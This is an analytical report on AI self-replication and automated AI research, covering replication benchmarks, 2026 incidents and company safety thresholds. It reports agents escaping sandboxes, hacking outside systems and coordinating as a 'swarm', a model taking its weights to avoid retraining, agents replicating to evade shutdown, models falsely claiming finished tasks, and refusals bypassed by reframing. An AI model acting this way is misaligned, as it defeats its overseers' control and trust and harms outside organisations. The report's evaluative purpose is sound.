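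Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle. If one country stops its companies from automating AI research and another does not, the first may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Türk warned of a "race to the bottom" and asked the United States and China to align their rules. At the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The campaigners reply that rivals have agreed before. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated during the Cold War, and the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The second example is encouraging but limited as evidence, because neither government probably wanted a machine to decide on a launch. Governments would also give up little by agreeing to a line against escaped copies, since none gains from a model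 it can't switch off, but a line against self-improvement would require both countries to give up something their companies are pursuing.

The campaigners also mention the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. A similar coalition on AI would include few of the companies that do the most advanced research but many of their customers, which is why Aguirre's proposal to exclude companies from markets resembles the Beijing scientists' plan. Exclusion would work better against unsafe products than against self-improvement. A government can examine a product on sale, but it would need inspectors or some other way to see inside a company to learn how much of the research there is done by AI.

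Some scientists doubt that the evidence justifies this much alarm. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and called for more effort to separate what is known from what is not, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. A ban would burden her employer, but her point about evidence does not depend on that. But the panel itself warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* records, and said in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

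A ban would also delay benefits. Türk rejects the argument that safety protections slow innovation, but a halt to automated research would slow some of it. If automation would double the pace of progress, and governments halted it for two years while human researchers carried on, the world would end the halt two years of ordinary progress behind where it would have been. Reaching that point at the doubled pace would take another year, so later advances would arrive a year late. That delay would be small compared with a catastrophe, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needs one of the delayed medicines.

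The calculation assumes that the halt ends. Under Brakel's condition, it would last until researchers have made self-improvement safe, but he does not say how to test for this or who would judge it. A strict halt would also stop automated safety research, which could delay the results needed to lift it.

If AI systems able to copy themselves were banned, developers could no longer publish the weights of capable agents, and countries without a leading AI company would lose systems that they can run and adapt for themselves. The leaders who signed the September call wanted stronger oversight that would not widen "the gap between countries" in who benefits from AI, and such a ban would make that harder. A ban on unapproved copying would leave published models available, but someone could still tell one to spread.

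## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

Enforcing the Beijing scientists' red line on copying would require testing whether models can copy themselves, and researchers have been building such tests since 2023. Models' scores have risen steeply, but each test leaves out some of what a real escape would take.

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran the first tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. It examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and found it ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Later that year, METR built four simple agents on leading models and gave them twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones, but METR warned that these results offered little assurance about the next generation of models. Those agents are long out of date, and their results now serve mainly as a baseline.

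### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, a larger set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain model weights, which may mean getting its own out of a guarded environment. It must obtain the money or compute to run new copies, and install itself on the new machines. Finally, it must persist, keeping its access to those machines and staying out of human control.

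The tests consist of 20 families of tasks. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. Agents worked in sealed environments, with outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies simulated where possible. In one family, an agent had to set up a working copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the testers checked whether the copy could do the same.

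The institute tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. These scores give the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. It is reasonable for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the chance of success if the first failure would alert a security team.

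Models did best with websites and programs that had well-defined interfaces. They could rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated identity check like those banks use, though the institute expected this to get easier as image generation improved. The models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up robust, lasting deployments from scratch.

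Some of these failures may reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task on which they had done nothing, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. A different prompt or further training might remove this unwillingness.

The AI Security Institute later reported that success on its simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it added that the improvement has come "only in controlled, simplified environments". The 60% is a success rate on separate tasks, not the chance that an agent could complete the whole process of replicating. An agent that had to get through four independent stages, with a 60% chance at each, would complete all four about 13% of the time.

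### The Fudan studies

By then, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported that AI systems could complete the whole process of copying themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), describes agents built on two open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. An agent using Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, made a live and separate copy of itself in 50% of trials. One using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, did so in 90%. Neither model was among the most capable of its time. The researchers also reported that the agents could use copying to avoid a shutdown and create chains of copies.

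In March 2025 the group extended the work to 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* presents this as the first end-to-end test, because earlier evaluators had scored the component skills separately and concluded that current systems could not yet replicate.

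"End-to-end" somewhat overstates the result, though, because the agent could already read its own weights and the researchers had given it access to the place where the copy would run. Critics therefore say that the studies test file handling, since a short script could also find the files, copy them and start a program. Pan and colleagues answer that nobody gave the agent such a script, so it had to work out the steps and deal with errors by itself. They take this as evidence of "self-perception, situational awareness and problem-solving capabilities".

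Both sides describe the trials accurately, but they disagree mostly about what the red line forbids. The researchers had asked for the copies but gave no help during the trials. The Beijing line requires human assistance as well as approval, so on a strict reading the agents crossed it, unless supplying the weights and the computer counts as assistance. The Seoul ministers' wording requires only approval, so it would not prohibit the copies.

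The studies are weaker evidence of danger than their titles suggest, because the researchers provided the things an escaped system would find hardest to get and keep. The critics' point about weights applies less to Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public, though an agent running on either model still lacks a computer to copy itself to.

Pan and colleagues warned that such systems would "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". This went well beyond their evidence, since their trials did not measure collusion or how long a copy would last. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of open-weight and proprietary models, found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including difficulty keeping track of earlier work and making decisions across several agents. This is compatible with the Fudan results, because making one copy is easier than keeping a line of copies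 going.

### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, the research group Palisade tested whether agents could copy a model to a second computer they had not been given access to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude's and GPT's weights are private, so the testers had them install a Qwen model instead.

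| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Its own | 33% | 27% |

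Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single initial instruction. In repeated trials, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps with only one attempt at each. A real agent could try again or try many targets at once.

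The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw, no defensive layers, and login details that real web applications rarely expose. The testers told the agent where to find the target, which also had the specialised chips the model needed. Palisade thinks finding such servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, but did not test whether the agent could do this.

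A second study had a similar outcome. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an agent that found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them in 53% of those cases, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had exploited a flaw, or about 37% of the time overall. The testers had given it ready-made tools for the copying, so the 88% is weak evidence that it could have copied itself without them.

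Even if a developer secures a model's weights, the model could in principle reproduce by training a successor on its own output. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested this and other methods, such as copying the weights with small random changes. It found that small language models could reproduce and evolve, and that selection improved them over generations. Training a successor this way remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model, so for now keeping the weights secure blocks the main route to reproduction.

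Most of these tests involve expensive chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) asked whether an AI system could spread on cheap household devices. The two Anthropic researchers first had a model with 9 billion weights try to set up another model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They also split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. Such a replicator would be slow, and they estimate that its numbers would take days to double.

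Zhou and Freeman tested the full cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete it. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) ("The Claude team is at it again"), an article on a Chinese financial news site. When each generation passed its notes on past errors to the next, the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate.

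According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right about the hacking, because the imitation devices could be entered without logging in. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. His objection about self-replication also has some merit, since GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and spread a much smaller model with 8 billion weights. "No agency" seems too strong, because GLM-5.2 found the machines and solved the installation problems without step-by-step instructions. But nobody has yet shown that the smaller model could do the same.

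### Ability, willingness and opportunity

All these agents were told to replicate, so their success rates measure ability, not whether a model would try unprompted or would have the opportunity. To copy itself, for example, a model with private weights would need access to those weights and a way to send them out.

Refusals give limited evidence of whether models are willing to copy themselves. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. Qwen models also refused often but inconsistently, and the testers could get around a refusal by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. A refusal shows that a model resists a suspicious request, but not that it has no tendency to copy itself for its own purposes.

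Other researchers have tested whether models try to copy themselves when doing so would be useful. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Palisade cites, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

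More ordinary pressures can also lead to copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an agent has to keep an online service running and balance the load across machines. In a newer version, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to reclaim resources. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. This result is hard to interpret because a competent engineer would also start more instances to keep a service running. The worrying cases are those in which the agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to spread.

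In May 2026, METR looked at all three conditions together, using information from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta about how they use unreleased models. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that models now have "the means, the motive, and the opportunity" for small rogue deployments inside these companies. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. It could use the company's own copy of the weights, so it would not need to smuggle them out.

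If a criminal directs a model to copy itself, and perhaps provides the first computer, tests need only measure whether the model is able to do it. Open-weight models already have considerable ability to copy themselves onto weakly defended targets.

### What happened outside the tests in 2026

The best-known incident of 2026 began when agents tried to cheat on a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI was running. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They got past the barriers blocking internet access on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face over the following days. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks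 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on 19 July.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, which is much easier than running a large model there. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. None of this was a copy of the models, which, as far as OpenAI's account shows, kept running on the company's own machines.

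The agents combined their efforts without copying themselves. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they used a shared software service as a message board, where they traded discoveries, divided up work and sometimes took on each other's goals. Some called themselves a "swarm". A rule against self-replication would not have covered this, since OpenAI had started the evaluation runs itself. That is a fairly serious gap if the underlying worry is many agents acting together without oversight.

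After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to attack a simulated target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic says that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of these cases. One of the three models stopped after it identified its target as real, but an older one continued after doing so.

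In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. The program was ordinary software and contained no copy of the model. The same run allows a small real-world comparison with RepliBench, because the model at one point needed a phone number and tried several ways to get money for it. Each attempt failed, and the model then found a free route that did not require a phone number. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. In an earlier case, Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a test environment, again without moving any weights.

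As of 5 December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI system copying its own weights to outside computers on its own initiative and keeping the copies running. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would notice such a case. Two of the organisations that Claude had attacked did not know about it until Anthropic told them. A large model would be easier to notice. Watkins, one of the security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, points out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Palisade replies that such transfers are routine in places where people work with AI, and that these places also have the suitable chips. A small model on neglected household devices could plausibly go unnoticed for longer.

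### What a pass or a fail would mean to a regulator

Failing a test is useful evidence when replication requires the failed step. The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench on the premise that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own. A developer could offer such a result as part of its case for releasing a model. The regulator would need to know that the model performed as well as it could, and that the testers had given it tools as good as those an outsider might add later.

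Interpreting a test result also requires knowing how many attempts the model made. GPT-5 failed in all 47 Palisade runs in which it did not refuse, but a model with a true success rate of 6% would fail 47 times in a row about 5% of the time. Given fifty independent attempts, that same model would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of the Palisade runs in which it did not refuse, and its successor, released three months later, succeeded in 81%.

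A regulator should almost entirely disregard an open-weight model's refusals to copy itself, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. A finding that the model tried and failed is also less likely to hold, because better software around the same model might let it succeed after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

If a model passes a self-replication test, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to copy itself, although a pass does not show that the model will escape or that its copies would survive. A developer that keeps the weights private would then have to show that the model has no opportunity to copy itself, and a regulator could inspect the developer's security and monitoring. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator has much less to inspect, because the remaining obstacles (chips,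 money and other people's defences) are outside the developer's control. The regulator would also have to check what the testers supplied, because starting a copy on a computer the model was given is much easier than finding, taking over and keeping control of one.

Passing these tests currently has few automatic consequences for a model. Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. Scores on these tests rose over the same period, so a pass will probably delay a release at either company only if a regulator requires it.

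## AI companies' own limits on automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of designing, training and testing AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI still do so even though they have relaxed their rules on models that copy themselves. All three see automated research as a likely route to recursive self-improvement. Only OpenAI's rules include an automatic halt, and OpenAI decides what would end it.

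### Three thresholds

OpenAI rewrote its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of the company's approach a year later. The framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then guard the model's weights more strictly. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it either works as a superhuman research agent or brings about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for a Critical model.

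The speed test has a clear numerical threshold, but it would trigger a halt late. At five times the 2024 pace, three months of research bring fifteen months of progress, so the acceleration would already be well under way. The research-agent test could give an earlier warning, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that OpenAI has not defined the superhuman researcher or the safeguards that would end a halt. According to the critique, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

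The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends tighter protection of the weights at each level. It also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it on a large scale internally. A failed review would presumably delay the model, but the framework has no automatic halt.

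Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed. It appears in version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the usual rate, automation is a plausible reason for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The usual rate means both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research.

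At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from the company's own models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and regular risk reports reviewed by at least one outside party. Some of this is already in place. Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. These precautions are useful, but none limits how much research AI may do or how fast.

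Anthropic also says that any developer at this point should be able to show, for example, that even a hostile government could not steal the weights and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following them alone. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes the same distinction in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic's unconditional commitment is to pursue the relevant goals on its own roadmap.

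### What the companies gave up

In 2024, Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint, but promised more testing and faster preparation if a model reached it. The company said it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought the ability, at the level first set, required those safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research in the same revision.

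OpenAI's 2023 framework covered replication under model autonomy. In 2025, the company moved it to a research category, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains is for risks that the company understands poorly or can't yet test well. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented machines. The company dropped that level in February 2025 and began to track whether models could reason well enough to undermine human control.

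The decisions to leave replication untracked were easier to defend when companies made them, because early agents were bad at copying themselves and the tests were crude. Since then, agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and the AI Security Institute and Palisade have published much better tests, so a lack of suitable tests is no longer a very good reason for not tracking replication.

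The companies also changed their promises to stop development. In 2023, OpenAI allowed further development only of models that it rated "high" or below after accounting for safeguards. It now allows development of a "critical" model if safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Both rules give credit for safeguards, so the change is smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's change was larger. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the required safeguards in place, whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has committed to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and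 it must then match them. It has not promised to delay if a rival is close behind and careless. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed an earlier warning line, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks before, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this line, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Much of that analysis remains, because Anthropic now covers the risk in its regular reports whether or not a model has crossed any line.

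### How much of the research AI does

Companies have published many figures on automation, which seem to give very different pictures of it. Ginns and colleagues collect several of them, including an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher at OpenAI over five months of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports the figures that Anthropic published in June. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers the findings that Google DeepMind published in an October report.

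| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude writes | More than 80% by June 2026, against low single figures in early 2025 |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds | 8 times the 2021–2025 level |
| Agent workdays per OpenAI researcher | 11 times as many as five months earlier |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI leads | 26% |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | About twice the earlier pace |
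| Pace at which Google DeepMind's models improve | No significant speed-up |

The last two rows measure results, while the rows above them measure activity. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if coding did become eight times as fast, a project would speed up by much less. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time, and planning experiments, waiting for them and interpreting them take the rest. A job that took 100 hours would then take 65, so the researcher would work about one and a half times as fast.

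The estimate for Anthropic's models comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator that ran the first replication tests. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

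Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess of 80%. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The index also consists of well-defined tasks, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's finding is still the best public evidence of acceleration at any company, because the evaluators saw private data and took no payment.

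### Why the figures disagree

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, as an example in Anthropic's policy shows. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute as the year before, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, which a company moving at double the pace must achieve in one year. If compute still only triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years' worth of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so research on methods must go three times as fast.

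Researchers also need chips for their experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), an analysis by a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so the pace of research on methods grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace with the same chips then takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. This is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff report informally.

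The agreement is weaker support than it seems. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, tripling the pace would take slightly less than five times the labour, and the staff would be overestimating their gain by more than a factor of two. Staff estimates have also been poor evidence before. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean AI help is worth as much as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely.

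The same arithmetic may explain Google DeepMind's result. Under Cotra's assumptions, if AI doubled its researchers' productivity, research on methods would go about 1.4 times as fast. With compute growing as before, the overall pace would rise by only about 20%, which is easy to miss in a noisy index. So the company could truthfully report both that AI writes most of its production code and that its progress has not sped up significantly. About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

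Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, gave a different account in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Things may have changed since the October report, or he may have been using the term more loosely. Companies also have reasons to emphasize automation to investors and play it down to regulators, who may find it worrying.

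### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's own statements show how much judgement is involved near a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold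 in mid-July.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, an earlier version of which had said that Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the determination came from "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not from current models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

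If METR's suspicion about July is right, the announcement came almost four months late. At twice the earlier pace, that delay equals nearly eight months of progress at the earlier rate. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below two, so no better reading of the same data would have settled the date.

The consequences were modest. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock-market listing") (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had put part of the policy into effect. The policy did not require a halt, but it does require a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. Anthropic had based its determination on future models, so it is debatable when this duty begins.

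On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its policy required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a commercial sacrifice, and it protects the public from misuse of new models. It does less about self-improvement, because a company can use a model for research without releasing it. A pause on release alone could even free chips for that research.

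### Calls to slow down, and who they are for

Anthropic had been warning about self-improvement for months by then. When it published its figures on code in June, it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In its view, a halt by one company would only change who leads.

In July, employees of the leading companies addressed the problem in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Some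 of them have a large say in how fast their companies move, so the statement is good evidence that people at the top of the industry take the danger seriously, and also evidence that they don't expect to act on it alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The calls for slower development in September began with an essay by Amodei. According to Martin, the companies' leaders prefer pacing to a pause because many in the industry assume that someone will eventually build the technology anyway, so the most they can hope for is enough delay to get safeguards ready first. Amodei has also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own AI research, an idea that appears in American bills as a deployment lag. With a three-month wait, a company whose models could design and train a successor in a week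 would still produce fewer than four generations a year. A waiting period also doesn't require anyone to decide whether progress has doubled or why.

Critics have also drawn on Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the company's business plan is to close the loop of self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing access inside the company, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

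The Future of Life Institute, which had drawn up the Asilomar principles, publicised a statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists among the signatories the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage. The institute also accused the company of abandoning its promise to pause and of removing tripwires. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement at once and to push for laws that would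 make its competitors stop too.

The charge about the promise to pause is fair, since Anthropic replaced a commitment that applied regardless of what rivals did with one that depends on their actions. The charge about tripwires is partly right, since Anthropic had removed one, but it had also declared a week earlier that it had crossed another. The institute overstates the agreement among experts when it says "experts agree" that self-improvement will quickly produce uncontrollable systems. The signatures are only partial evidence of support for stopping self-improvement, because the statement asked people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "bid for technological dominance", which someone could want for other reasons.

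Anthropic argues in its defence that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but whether that is true depends on how far ahead it is. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could wait almost three months and still be first. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its policy, so it promises to delay when it has a clear lead. But the promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Because competitors keep their unreleased models secret, Anthropic will rarely have such evidence, even when it is ahead.

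### Who decides, and who can waive the rule

Someone other than the party it binds must decide when a prohibition applies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve the decision to continue if the case for it relies heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway. The trust can demand an outside review, but no outsider can order the company to stop development.

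OpenAI has a similar arrangement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the leadership. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that they must have crossed the Critical line for cyberattacks, while OpenAI was treating its newest model as High. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also gives the opposing reading, that the line might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. Only OpenAI could decide which reading applied. Companies do sometimes rule against themselves, as OpenAI did when it later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a newer model.

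All three companies can also change their rules, including when a limit would most disadvantage them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and three of them altered or clarified the threshold for automated research. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. There is a good argument for this exception, since steady progress gives people time to react. But Anthropic benefits from the exception it wrote, and its board can approve another after only consulting the trust. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that its adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar rules.

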